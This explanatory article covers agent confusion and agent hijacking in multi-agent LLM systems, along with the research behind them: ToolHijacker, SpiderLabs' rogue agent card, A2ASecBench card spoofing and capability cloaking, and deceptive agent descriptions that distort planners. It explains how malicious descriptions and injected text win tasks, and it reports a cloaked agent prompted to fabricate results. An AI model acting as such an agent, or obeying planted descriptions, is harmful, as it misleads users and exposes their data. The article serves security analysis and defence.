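# Agent confusion and agent hijacking: malicious and replaced agents in multi-agent LLM systems

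## What are agent confusion and agent hijacking?

Agent confusion and agent hijacking are two attacks on multi-agent large language model (LLM) systems, in which several programs, most of them driven by an LLM, split a task. In agent confusion, an attacker tricks the system into giving work to the wrong agent, typically a malicious one that advertises more desirable capabilities. In agent hijacking, the attacker replaces one of the system's existing agents with a malicious version. Both attacks give a malicious agent part of the user's task, so it can copy the data it receives and return false results.

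Such systems usually contain a planner, an LLM-driven component that splits the task and assigns the parts to worker agents. (Other authors call the planner an orchestrator, a host agent or a planning manager.) Many worker agents call tools, such as a database or a web search. In the simplest case, the developers fix the list of worker agents in advance. Ciancaglini, Balduzzi and colleagues described this as the normal arrangement in *The Road to Agentic AI* (published by the security company Trend Micro on July 28, 2025), but they had begun to see systems that fetch specialised agents on demand. Those agents have to come from an agent repository, which is any catalogue or marketplace that offers agents written by others. A registry is a repository that also keeps authoritative records of who owns each name and which versions exist.

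Two open protocols make this kind of borrowing practical. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, lets agents find and call tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets agents find and call one another. An A2A caller gets a card, a task number and a series of status updates, but never sees the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026).

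Suppose a user asks a company's travel planner for a trip to San Francisco in June. In Ciancaglini and colleagues' example of the same request, the planner turns it into a goal with exact dates, then into steps (find flights, find hotels, add up the costs, sort by price). Suppose this planner also books and pays for the trip, using flight, hotel and payment agents written by strangers. The flight agent will learn when the user is away from home, and the payment agent will handle a card number.

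### From discovery to use

To assign the hotel search, the planner needs to know which hotel agents exist and what they do. The provider of an A2A agent publishes this information in an agent card, a JSON file (structured text that a program can parse) containing the agent's name, description, skills and address. The description tells the planner in natural language what the agent can do. Google Cloud's reference page for version 1 of the protocol, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, lists fourteen fields for the card, eight of them required. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) marks the four that contain natural language for an LLM to read.

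| Field | Required | Contents | Free text for an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| name | yes | a readable name for the agent | yes |
| description | yes | the agent's purpose, in prose | yes |
| skills | yes | a list of abilities, each with an identifier, a name, a prose description and keywords; sample requests are optional | yes |
| provider | no | the publishing organisation and its website | yes |
| supportedInterfaces | yes | the addresses at which the agent accepts requests, in order of preference | no |
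| version | yes | the agent's version number | no |
| capabilities | yes | protocol features, such as streaming | no |
| defaultInputModes, defaultOutputModes | yes | the media types that the agent accepts and returns | no |
| securitySchemes, securityRequirements | no | how a caller must authenticate itself | no |
| signatures | no | cryptographic signatures computed for the card | no |
| documentationUrl, iconUrl | no | links to further documentation and an icon | no |

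The provider writes all of this, including the version number. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that the A2A specification gives no guidance on judging whether to trust a card, beyond checking its format. The list of skills matters most. According to Ghumare, a routing agent reads it to decide whether to send any work, and its sample requests are "closer to product copy than to documentation". Honest providers therefore have good reason to polish the same text that an attacker would exaggerate.

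Guirao Aguilera and colleagues divide the path from discovery to use into five steps. In the travel example they look like this:

1. The user submits the request, and the planner obtains the web addresses of candidate hotel agents.
2. The planner requests the agent card at each address.
3. The providers' servers return the cards. The planner's software copies their free text into the LLM's context, the body of text from which the model produces its next output, so that the hotel agents' descriptions now sit beside the user's own request.
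4. On the basis of that text, the LLM chooses a hotel agent.
5. The planner sends the chosen agent its part of the task, along with the travel dates and the guest's details. The agent does the work and returns a result, which the planner delivers to the user or feeds into later steps.

A2A leaves open where the addresses come from. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes three options. The planner can look for a card at a fixed path on a domain it already has, query a curated registry for agents with a given skill, or take the details from its own configuration. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, separates discovery before a task begins from discovery during the task, when a need comes up. These differences matter for security because a language model chooses the agents if the planner queries a registry halfway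 through a booking, whereas a person has chosen them if an engineer typed their addresses into a configuration file.

According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, the danger begins at the third step, when the model receives text from a stranger as input. The stranger's agent has not yet run, and no human has reviewed the text.

### The two definitions

Ciancaglini and colleagues listed the attacks that each layer of an agentic system is open to, including agent confusion and agent hijacking. In agent confusion, the attacker tricks the planner into choosing the wrong agent for a task, for instance by placing malicious agents "that expose more desirable capabilities" in the repository. Agent hijacking is "replacing a known version of an agent with a malicious one".

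Tools are open to similar attacks. In tool confusion, the attacker gets an agent to choose the wrong tool, either by inducing a selection error or by making a malicious tool look preferable in a repository. In tool hijacking, the attacker takes over the interface through which the agent fetches the tool, for example by attacking the domain name system (DNS), which translates domain names into network addresses. The article defines tool hijacking by the attacker's route, but agent hijacking by its result, which is that the agent is replaced. Defining agent hijacking by its result is more useful because an attacker can also replace an agent in other ways, such as breaking into the provider's server.

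Agent confusion could affect the choice of hotel agent. An attacker publishes a new hotel agent whose card advertises lower prices and wider coverage than any other. The honest hotel agents are still in the repository, unchanged, but the planner compares the descriptions and picks the attacker's agent. Hijacking would more likely affect the payment agent, which the company has used for a year without trouble. The attacker gains control of the provider's server and puts different code behind the same name and address. The planner then chooses the same payment agent as it did the day before, although that agent is no longer safe to use.

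A defense against agent confusion, which corrupts the planner's choice of agent, may do nothing against hijacking, which corrupts an agent that has already been chosen. For example, a company that uses only a short list of approved agents has little to fear from confusion, because the attacker's advertisement never reaches the planner. But the same list helps a hijacker by identifying the agents that nobody checks any more.

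Guirao Aguilera and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their "malicious provider" registers a domain, which costs little, and publishes a deceptive card from the start. In their other scenario, an attacker compromises a legitimate provider and replaces its card. They consider this more severe because it subverts whitelists and manual vetting. Their distinction covers only cards, so it leaves out a hijacker who changes the running code but not the card. Inspecting the card would not reveal that attack.

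Some attacks are close to the border between confusion and hijacking. *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) describes a malicious server that poses as a trusted company using a fake name, a fake logo or a lookalike address. The attack is confusion if the planner picks the fake server from a list that also includes the genuine one. It is hijacking if the attacker has tampered with DNS so that requests for the genuine address go to the fake server, even though the fake server may be identical in both cases.

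Much of this was a forecast when Ciancaglini and colleagues wrote. They had not yet seen tool or agent repositories in use, but expected them to appear soon because MCP and A2A were developing quickly. They also thought a proper tool confusion attack was still to come, because systems at the time could not find and select tools fully autonomously.

Such repositories now exist. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* reports that researchers including Ciancaglini and Balduzzi crawled four MCP directories between November 2025 and March 2026 and identified 9,695 distinct servers. Google's own registry for agents became generally available on June 18, 2026, with support for A2A version 1.0, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Registry release notes*. On Google Cloud's website, Dantas addresses developers who want to sell third-party agents through the company's marketplace. Agents are still scarce on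 the open web by comparison. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 agent cards. This count would exclude agents listed only in private registries.

### Prompt injection, and the other meaning of "agent hijacking"

Prompt injection is a different attack, in which an LLM obeys instructions in text it was supposed to treat as data. For example, a hotel's web page might contain hidden instructions addressed to language models. An honest hotel agent, correctly chosen and never replaced, opens the page to check room prices and begins to follow them. No agent in the system is malicious. Ciancaglini and colleagues also treat this as a separate case, which they call agent role subversion.

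*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) studies attacks through web pages and files, and explicitly assumes that all the agents are benign. In the simplest attack, a worker agent opens a file whose contents imitate an error report. The worker passes the report on, the planner treats it as a genuine status message from a trusted agent, and another agent runs the code in the file. When the attack came through web pages, three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) ran malicious code in 45 to 64% of trials, averaged across models. The paper calls this kind of attack control-flow hijacking. It distinguishes it from ordinary indirect prompt injection because it targets the messages agents use to coordinate their work, and because earlier injection attacks almost never got these systems to execute malicious code.

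The US AI Safety Institute, a government body that has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had already defined "agent hijacking" differently, as a type of indirect prompt injection in which the attacker puts malicious instructions into data that an agent may take in. That definition appears in the institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a code base for testing agents, and in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released on January 17, 2025, six months before the Trend Micro article. About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* still treated "agent hijacking" and "indirect prompt injection" as synonyms.

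Most figures on agent hijacking are about prompt injection. In CAISI's January 2025 tests, for example, attacks designed for one model raised the attack success rate against it from 11% to 81%. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attack met the experimenters' criterion of success. Here it measures how often an honest agent obeyed planted text, which doesn't show how easily someone can replace an agent.

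Prompt injection can still be used to cause agent confusion, because an agent card is text from an untrusted source and its author can include instructions to the planner. But the author can also get the planner to choose the agent through exaggerated claims alone, without any instructions. Researchers have measured both kinds of attack.

### The comparison with software packages

Attackers have long exploited programmers' reliance on strangers' code from package repositories such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. In typosquatting, the attacker publishes a package whose name is a likely misspelling of a popular package's name, so that someone who mistypes the name installs the attacker's package. In dependency confusion, the attacker learns the name of a package that a company uses internally and publishes another under the same name in a public repository. A carelessly configured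 installer then fetches the public one, often because it has a higher version number. Like agent confusion, both attacks leave the genuine item intact and cause the wrong one to be chosen.

Agent hijacking is closer to the takeover of an existing package, where the attacker releases a poisoned update under the real maintainer's name. Ciancaglini and colleagues liken tool hijacking to past attacks on software repositories. Both patterns have counterparts among tools. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, found that weak vetting and ownership checks at MCP registries let in both adversarial and hijacked servers. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) extends the idea of a supply chain to run time, when an attacker can plant malicious content in the data and capabilities an agent picks up as it works, without touching the model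 or the infrastructure.

The comparison fails because the two systems choose differently. A package installer matches a name and applies fixed rules about sources and versions, ignoring the package's description. A false claim in that description helps an attacker only if it persuades a programmer. In a multi-agent system, a language model reads the agents' descriptions and chooses among them. An attacker can therefore succeed with a description that seems to suit the task better than the others, without relying on a typing error or a clash of names.

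Something close to this has already happened. PC Gamer's *Welcome to the internet in 2026* (2026) covers research by the browser company Island on fake code repositories posing as MCP servers and as skills, which are add-on abilities for agents. Earlier fakes had to get past a person who could assess them. Island's researchers say an AI agent looking for a new capability can find such a repository on its own, mistake the attacker's readme for real documentation and give the user the installation instructions.

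Changes to a package can also be easier to detect than changes to an agent. An installed package is a set of files on the user's machine, so the user can compare them with an earlier copy. An A2A agent typically runs on its provider's server, where the caller can't see the code, so someone could replace that code without changing anything on the caller's side.

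## How does a malicious agent get a planner to choose it?

A planner with four agents to choose from can read all four cards, but a repository may hold thousands of agents, too many for an LLM to read about at every request. Larger systems therefore often choose in two steps. A search program shortlists the agents whose descriptions are most similar to the task, then an LLM reads the shortlist and picks one. *BiasBusters* (2025), a study of how LLMs choose among equivalent tools, describes this process for tools rather than agents, and much of the experimental evidence also comes from tools.

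### Search, then choice

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, define both steps mathematically. Let q be the task and D the collection of all descriptions. Two encoders, f_q for tasks and f_d for descriptions, turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The search program measures the similarity between the task's vector and each description's vector, for example by the cosine of the angle between them, and keeps the k descriptions with the highest scores:

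D_k = the k descriptions d in D with the largest Sim(f_q(q), f_d(d))

The LLM then receives the task and the shortlist D_k in a single prompt and outputs the name of one tool. Shi and colleagues normally set k to 5. An attacker's chance of getting the task is therefore a product of two probabilities:

P(chosen) = P(shortlisted) × P(chosen if shortlisted)

If either one is close to zero, the attack fails.

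Suppose the travel planner needs a hotel in San Francisco for two guests in June and searches a repository of several thousand agents. The search program filters out irrelevant agents, such as tax advisers and weather services. To pass this filter, the attacker's description has to resemble a request for a hotel, so it should mention rooms, dates, guests and prices. A general claim to be good at everything would probably score badly because it has little in common with the request. The attacker can pass this step easily by describing what an honest hotel agent does.

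The planner now has five cards, all describing agents that find hotels. Relevance no longer separates them, so the choice depends on what else the cards contain, such as claims about accuracy, coverage or price. Suppose an honest provider writes that its agent covers 400 hotels in the city and quotes the right price 94% of the time. The attacker writes that its agent covers every hotel and is right 99.8% of the time. The planner has no record of past bookings to check these figures against, and it can't inspect either agent's code. If it believes both cards, the attacker's agent is the better choice. The search step makes the problem worse because it removes the agents that differ most from one another, leaving a group in which a small false claim can decide the choice.

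LLMs also have preferences that have little to do with quality. *BiasBusters* gave seven LLMs sets of tools that did the same job, with no attacker involved. The models either kept choosing one provider or favored tools listed earlier.

### The agent-in-the-middle demonstration

In *Agent In the Middle*, SpiderLabs, a research team at the security company LevelBlue, tested only the second step. In its scenario, an attacker has already broken into one agent, perhaps through a flaw in its operating system. The attacker rewrites that agent's card so that the planner will send it every task, not just the ones that suit it, and can then read the data that passes through. The break-in is agent hijacking, and the attacker uses the hijacked agent to cause agent confusion.

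In the demonstration, a planner could choose from four dummy agents: one that repeated text, one that reported the weather, one that converted currencies and a rogue. Each agent's card described it in a sentence or two. The rogue's description exaggerated its abilities and included an instruction to pick it for every task. When asked what one British pound was worth in US dollars, the planner chose the rogue. Its written reasoning described the currency converter as directly relevant to the question, and at one point as the most appropriate agent. It still chose the rogue, citing that agent's general superiority and the priority it supposedly gave to tasks.

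An attacker in this position could return a slightly wrong exchange rate, which the user or another agent would then act on.

The demonstration is a proof of concept, with one question and one unnamed model. The rogue agent's card contained both an exaggerated claim and an instruction, so we can't tell whether exaggeration alone would have been enough. The planner also read all four cards, so the demonstration didn't test whether a search would return the rogue's description.

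### ToolHijacker

Shi and colleagues tested both steps together. Their program, ToolHijacker, automatically writes the description of a malicious tool for a task that the attacker wants to capture. They assumed an attacker who can't see the users' requests, the other tools' descriptions, the search program or the LLM, and can't send test queries to the system.

Such an attacker builds an imitation of the system and practises on it. Shi and colleagues used five invented requests per task, each with four invented rival tools. ToolHijacker writes the description in two parts. The first part resembles the likely requests, so that the search program finds it. The second part has to make the LLM prefer the tool to its rivals. In the simpler version of the attack, one LLM proposes variants of this second part, a stand-in for the target LLM chooses among the tools, and the most successful variants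 go into the next round. (The other version uses gradients, which are calculations of how small changes in a text affect a model's output, and requires a stand-in model whose inner workings are open to the attacker.)

The real test used two public collections, MetaTool with 199 tools and ToolBench with 9,650. For each collection, the researchers picked ten tasks, phrased each in 100 ways, and added one malicious tool for the task under attack. The table gives the results for the simpler version, with the MetaTool figure first in each cell and the ToolBench figure second.

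| LLM | Chose a correct tool, no attack | Chose the malicious tool, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 96.7% / 97.1% | 98.2% / 91.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 98.9% / 90.5% | 94.0% / 80.6% |
| Llama-3 70B | 98.2% / 97.2% | 97.0% / 82.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% / 97.2% | 99.6% / 90.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 99.2% / 97.2% | 85.4% / 82.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.9% / 97.8% | 92.1% / 93.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.8% / 97.3% | 91.0% / 77.7% |
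| GPT-4o | 99.6% / 98.4% | 96.7% / 88.2% |

The models chose tools well when nobody interfered, so the results in the second column aren't explained by a general weakness at choosing tools. ToolHijacker tuned these descriptions on Llama-3.3 70B, and they worked almost as well on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the attacker didn't need to tune them on the target model. Shi and colleagues suggest that LLMs respond similarly because their developers train them on overlapping data.

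The search step offered little protection, even in the large collection. The malicious tool made the shortlist of five for 99.9% of requests in MetaTool and 96.1% in ToolBench. In a separate test on one MetaTool task, Shi and colleagues cut the shortlist to a single tool, so the LLM had no choice to make. The malicious tool was still the one shortlisted 89% of the time.

They also removed each part of the description in turn, using the same task and GPT-4o. With the complete description, the tool reached the shortlist in every trial, and GPT-4o chose it in 99%. With only the part written for the search, the tool still reached every shortlist, but GPT-4o chose it in just 5% of trials, compared with the 20% expected from a random pick among five. With only the part written for the LLM, the tool reached the shortlist in 65% of trials and was chosen in 63%, so GPT-4o chose it nearly every time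 it was shortlisted. In the travel example, a malicious hotel agent with an ordinary description would reach the planner, but the planner would probably choose another agent.

Tool descriptions that merely ordered the model to choose the tool did much worse. GPT-4o obeyed them for 6.0% of requests in MetaTool and 24.8% in ToolBench. Shi and colleagues attribute the failures of such attacks to the search, which seldom shortlists text irrelevant to the request. SpiderLabs' rogue agent might therefore have failed in a large repository, but a planner with four agents has no search to filter it out.

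Shi and colleagues classify ToolHijacker as prompt injection, although they say its descriptions contain no conspicuous instructions and keep to the task and the tool's functions. The attack therefore falls somewhere between an injected command and very effective advertising.

### How much can wording alone achieve?

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of advertising in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, which they later presented at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, as *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*. They started from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model receives a request and one tool that can handle it. They added a second tool with an identical interface and changed only its description. They ran each case twice, with the edited tool listed first and then second, because models may favor whatever comes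 first in a list. They counted how often the model called each tool correctly.

The first round of experiments used GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. The edits were of a kind that any marketing department would recognise:

- assertive phrasing;
- a claim that the developers actively maintain the tool;
- the names of well-known companies, such as Google or OpenAI;
- numbers that suggest quality or popularity;
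- an example of use;
- a longer or shorter text, a different tone, or several languages.

Assertive phrasing had the largest effect of any single edit to a tool's description. GPT-4.1 chose tools with assertive descriptions up to seven times more often than the originals. Claims of active maintenance also had a large effect, and mentioning a company name reliably made a tool more likely to be chosen. Combining several edits had the strongest effect.

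Faghih and colleagues then tested the most effective edits against one another on 17 open and closed models of various sizes. Assertive phrasing and the combined edit performed best. Claims that a tool was maintained worked especially well on proprietary models. Larger models and models trained to reason step by step were still vulnerable, much like the others. The researchers attribute the problem to the fact that a tool's description need not match what the tool does.

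A test between two identical tools is arguably artificial. The model has no good reason to prefer either, so even a weak cue can decide its choice, whereas real competitors would differ in ways that matter. This is a reasonable concern for a small, varied set of agents, but less so for a large repository, where the search step tends to return candidates that are almost equally suitable.

### Joining the plan beside an honest agent

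A malicious tool can get into a plan without being chosen over an honest one, by claiming to be necessary for another tool. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes such tools. In its example, a popular video search tool expects its input in an unusual format. A malicious tool offers to prepare that input, and the LLM runs it just before the search. The malicious tool does prepare the input, but it can also copy the user's query or alter the search terms so that the honest tool returns misleading results.

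The researchers tested 66 real tools from two widely used development frameworks, LangChain and Llama-Index, by automatically generating a malicious companion for each. At least 75% of the tools allowed such a companion into the workflow. Among those, the companion could collect data from the workflow in 72% of cases and corrupt it in 68%.

In the travel example, an attacker could publish an agent that offers to check passenger names and dates before they go to the flight agent. The planner would still book through the legitimate flight agent, and the user would get the right ticket. Someone who checked only which flight agent the planner picked would not notice the attack.

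### What carries over from tools to agents?

A planner chooses an agent in nearly the same way that an LLM chooses a tool. The LLM sees a tool as a name, a description and a list of inputs, and an A2A agent as a name, a description and a list of skills. In both cases a stranger wrote the text, and the model has to infer quality from it. An agent card offers more room for persuasion because it describes each skill separately. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey of open agent networks, draws the same conclusion from ToolHijacker. It treats discovery as a critical point for security and adds reputation summaries and registry records to the material that an attacker might manipulate.

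The exact success rates are less likely to carry over. ToolHijacker's figures depend on a large collection of tools and a particular kind of search, while many multi-agent systems have a handful of agents and no search. Some don't let a model choose the agent. The sample system A2A-MCP used a fixed address, so *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) had to replace it with a step in which an LLM picks from a list of agent cards for its tests on booking plane tickets.

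Planners decide how to split the task as well as which agents to use. *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (2026) describes attacks in which a malicious agent description distorts the way the planner splits the task, even though the planner never assigns that agent any work.

A wrong choice is likely to do more harm when the component is an agent rather than a tool. A currency tool receives an amount and two currency codes, while a hotel agent receives a whole part of the trip and may ask for more information as it goes. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a planner misled by a card may disclose the context of the task to the attacker's agent and expose later stages of the workflow to that agent's outputs.

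### Can planners tell copied cards apart?

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, covers six attacks on systems that use A2A. The researchers ran the attacks on a system built from the A2A project's official samples, with a planner and three remote agents, all based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They adapted the system to travel, healthcare and finance. In two of the attacks, card spoofing and capability cloaking, a malicious agent poses as an acceptable one.

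To test card spoofing, an LLM wrote a genuine agent card and a set of slightly altered copies. One copy might swap a letter in the agent's name for a Cyrillic lookalike, while another might have a higher version number or a different web address. A model acting as the planner saw all the cards at once and had to choose one by number. Each domain had 100 such cases. The attack counted as successful whenever the model failed to pick the genuine card. The average success rate across the models tested (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4) was 82.0% in travel, 81.6% in healthcare and 82.8% in finance.

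These rates look alarming until one works out what guessing would produce. With one genuine card and ten copies, a random choice misses the genuine card ten times out of eleven, or 91% of the time. The models therefore did somewhat better than chance, picking the genuine card in about 18% of cases where guessing would have found it in 9%. (The number of copies is itself uncertain. The main text gives ten copies and one genuine card, but the prompts in the appendix speak of ten cards in total and list nine kinds of alteration. With nine copies, the rate for guessing would be 90%.)

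The appendix also reports what happened with fewer copies, and how often a copy came first when the cards were ranked:

| Altered copies | Attack success by random choice | Attack success reported |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 76% |
| 5 | 83% | 87% |
| 7 | 87.5% | 95% |
| 10, main test | 91% | about 82% |
| 10, ranking test | 91% | 99% |

Li and colleagues take the rise from 76% to 95% to mean that a few more copies make discovery fail almost completely. But much of the rise would occur even if the models chose at random, because each extra copy lowers the chance of picking the genuine card. The results for seven copies and for the ranking test exceed chance, which would mean that the models preferred the copies. However, the main test suggests the opposite, and the paper doesn't reconcile that test's 82% with the 99%. The results may differ because the main figure averages several models.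 The order of the cards may also matter, given what *BiasBusters* found about tools.

The scoring rule has another problem. According to the prompts that generated the copies, each copy differs from the genuine card in only one respect, and only one of the nine kinds of alteration changes the address. A planner that picked a copy with any of the other eight alterations would still have sent the task to the genuine agent. A real attacker would change the address every time and might change nothing else.

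The basic prompt asks for a card that can do the job, and almost every copy meets that request because it advertises the same abilities as the original. A second prompt warns of lookalikes and lists security checks, but the averages for the three domains don't separate results from the two prompts. The safest reading is that planners can't reliably distinguish a genuine card from close copies. That would help an attacker who floods a repository with imitations of a popular hotel agent, because each imitation would take a share of the bookings. The experiment doesn't provide good evidence that the copies attract planners the way ToolHijacker's descriptions do.

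### Capability cloaking

In capability cloaking, the agent's card is valid and looks harmless, but the running agent has functions that the card omits. Li and colleagues define an agent as cloaked if its set of actual capabilities, U_act, contains anything missing from its set of declared capabilities, U_decl.

The researchers put one cloaked agent into an otherwise honest system and gave the system ordinary tasks. They counted the attack as successful if the system did not detect the agent, and it succeeded in 100% of trials in all three domains. The system had little means of detection because A2A hides an agent's inner workings and the sample system had no monitoring to flag behavior inconsistent with the agent's card. Li and colleagues call for such monitoring.

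The prompt printed for the cloaked agent, however, told it to invent its answers, multiply all numbers by a factor between 100 and 1,000, and label the output as fabricated for a security demonstration. A planner that checked the results for plausibility could have caught this without seeing any code. The 100% result therefore suggests that the planner accepted the output without much scrutiny. It doesn't measure how often a properly monitored system would miss a cloaked agent that was trying to hide.

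The effect on the users' tasks is more informative. Li and colleagues scored the system on ordinary tasks with and without the cloaked agent:

| Domain | Score without cloaked agent | Score with cloaked agent | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.853 | 0.682 | 20% |
| Healthcare | 0.872 | 0.595 | 32% |
| Finance | 0.962 | 0.749 | 22% |

If three agents shared the work equally and one produced nothing useful, the score would fall by about a third. The drops in the table are about that size or smaller, which is consistent with one agent spoiling its own share of the work while the others neither repair the damage nor spread it much further. The score also doesn't measure harm that leaves the task intact. It would not change if a hotel agent booked the right room but secretly copied the guest's passport details, and an attacker who wanted to stay in the system would have good reason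 to behave this way.

The other four attacks abuse the way A2A systems handle tasks, requests and results, for example by trapping agents in an endless loop, and each succeeded in every trial. Li and colleagues tested a commercial-grade filter, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, only against those four. On another protocol, the Agent Network Protocol, spoofing succeeded 98% of the time and cloaking 100%. They didn't test either attack on LangGraph, a framework for building agents, because it has no autonomous discovery to exploit.

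### Would newer planners choose better?

ToolHijacker, the experiments on wording and A2ASecBench all used models released between 2023 and 2025. Even *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, from October 2026, used GPT-4o and Gemini Pro to make the choice. Today's planners may well perform differently.

Models already differed widely in a related test. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) placed persuasive text in the path of agents that were using websites, and counted how often it diverted them from their task. Over 630 trials per model, the rate was 13% for GPT-5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 43% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were also the best at the ordinary tasks, so their resistance didn't come from a general failure to act. (LLaMA 4 Maverick gave way in only 17% of trials, but it completed just 22% of the ordinary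 tasks.)

A model that resists planted instructions would probably recognize a card like that of SpiderLabs' rogue agent, which openly demanded every task, as manipulation. It might also discount assertive phrasing, although the reasoning models in Faghih and colleagues' study did not do so reliably. A false but plausible figure is harder to detect. If one hotel agent claims to be right 94% of the time and another claims 99.8%, the planner cannot tell from the cards alone which claim is true, however well it reasons. It would need other evidence, such as a record of how each agent had performed for earlier customers.

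## Can an agent's description do harm if the agent is never used?

An agent's description can do harm before the agent is chosen, unlike ToolHijacker's malicious tool, which can do nothing until an LLM chooses it. A planner reads the descriptions first, and they can affect the whole plan, including the work it gives to honest agents. Yu, Ma and colleagues measured this effect in *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* by adding text to one agent's description without changing its code. In the worst case, the system then solved fewer than half as many tasks as before.

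### Why one description can affect other agents

Yu and colleagues write the plan as a function of two inputs:

π = p(x, D)

Here x is the user's request, D is the set of all the descriptions the planner can see, p is the planner and π is the plan. To analyse a plan, they break it into four parts:

π = (S, E, g, U)

- S is the set of subtasks, such as finding flights, finding hotels and adding up the costs.
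- E is the set of dependencies between subtasks. Adding up the costs, for example, depends on both searches.
- g assigns each subtask to an agent.
- U contains the instructions for each subtask, such as the dates, the number of guests and the form in which the agent should return its results.

When an attacker rewrites one description, D becomes D′ and the planner produces a new plan, π′ = p(x, D′). An attacker who wants to win the task needs g to assign at least one subtask to their agent, but an attacker who only wants to spoil the plan does not. The planner takes all of D as input, so a single description can change the number of subtasks, their order, the choice among the other agents and the instructions those agents receive. In conventional software, by contrast, the documentation of one function has no effect on how a program calls another.

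The attacker in this study controls only the text of one agent's description. The user's request is harmless, and the planner, the tools and every agent's code work as intended. The attacker might copy a useful agent from a marketplace and republish it with a few extra sentences in its description. Once a company registers the agent, the planner reads those sentences for every later request. Defenses that isolate agents or monitor them as they run act only after the planner has made its plan, so they never inspect the description.

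### Eight ways to distort a plan

Yu and colleagues devised eight strategies, which they group by the part of the plan under attack. Three of them change how the planner divides the task:

- *Over-fragmentation* presents small subtasks as easy and complex ones as error-prone, so the planner splits work that belongs together.
- *Under-decomposition* presents handoffs between agents as a source of delay and lost information, so the planner merges work that it should keep separate.
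- *Dependency disruption* presents repeated checking as necessary to avoid errors, so the planner adds subtasks that only verify earlier ones.

Two strategies change which agent the planner assigns to a task. In *over-assignment*, the text portrays some agent as reliable and widely applicable, so the planner gives it work outside its competence. In *agent exclusion*, the text portrays an agent as unreliable or unsuitable, so the planner avoids it. Both are forms of agent confusion because the planner chooses the wrong agent, though that agent can be honest.

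The last group changes the instructions. *Overworking* makes the planner demand exhaustive effort, such as opening every search result and following every link on each page. *Intermediate output suppression* discourages the planner from asking one agent for something the next one needs. For instance, if an agent saves a file without reporting where, the next agent has to search for it. *Planner prior misguidance* encourages the planner to settle on one interpretation of an ambiguous request before any agent has gathered evidence.

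Much of this would be reasonable advice in moderation, since good planners check results and avoid needless handoffs. The added text also doesn't have to say anything false about the agent, so a reviewer who compared the description with the agent's code might find nothing wrong.

### The experiment

The researchers built their test system on the AutoGen framework. A planner directed seven worker agents, which handled databases, web browsing, documents, multimedia, Python code, terminal commands and general reasoning. The planner and the workers all used DeepSeek-V3.2. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions that often require web searches or the analysis of files. For each strategy, the researchers changed only the database agent's description, adding the misleading text to the end of the original.

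The planner's standing instructions ruled out some of the plans that the attacks aimed to produce. They prohibited it from prescribing methods or adding its own assumptions, and warned it against splitting work that a single agent could do. They also provided for a reviewer agent that could reject a plan. The attacks still changed the plans in the intended directions:

| Strategy | Planning measure, before → after | Tasks solved | Tokens per task (thousands) | Seconds per task |
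|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 84.31% | 1,518 | 902 |
| Over-fragmentation | subtasks per task: 2.00 → 6.30 | 68.63% | 1,562 | 1,912 |
| Under-decomposition | subtasks per task: 2.00 → 1.00 | 72.55% | 1,032 | 638 |
| Dependency disruption | subtasks that only check others: 4.72% → 48.54% | 56.86% | 3,218 | 1,769 |
| Over-assignment | plans using the terminal agent: 1.89% → 13.21% | 72.55% | 1,506 | 862 |
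| Agent exclusion | plans using the web agent: 60.38% → 3.77% | 37.25% | 193 | 521 |
| Overworking | subtasks demanding needless effort: 39.62% → 54.40% | 66.67% | 2,043 | 1,252 |
| Intermediate output suppression | needed results not requested: 19.61% → 55.56% | 72.55% | 1,454 | 887 |
| Planner prior misguidance | subtasks fixing an interpretation too early: 10.38% → 18.58% | 74.51% | 1,288 | 885 |

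Steering the planner away from the web agent did by far the most damage. It also cut token use by 87% and time per task by 42%, presumably because the system skipped research it needed. An operator who watched only for increases in token use or run time would have seen an improvement. The damage was so large because these tasks depended heavily on the web agent, which appeared in most of the original plans. Excluding an agent that the planner rarely used would probably have done much less harm.

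Over-fragmentation roughly doubled the run time but barely changed the number of tokens, so the system seems to have spent the extra time passing work along a longer chain. Dependency disruption more than doubled token use, yet all that extra checking came with a much lower success rate. (In one passage Yu and colleagues put the rise in tokens at 11.93%, and in another they write that run time more than tripled. Their tables imply that each rose by about 112% at most.)

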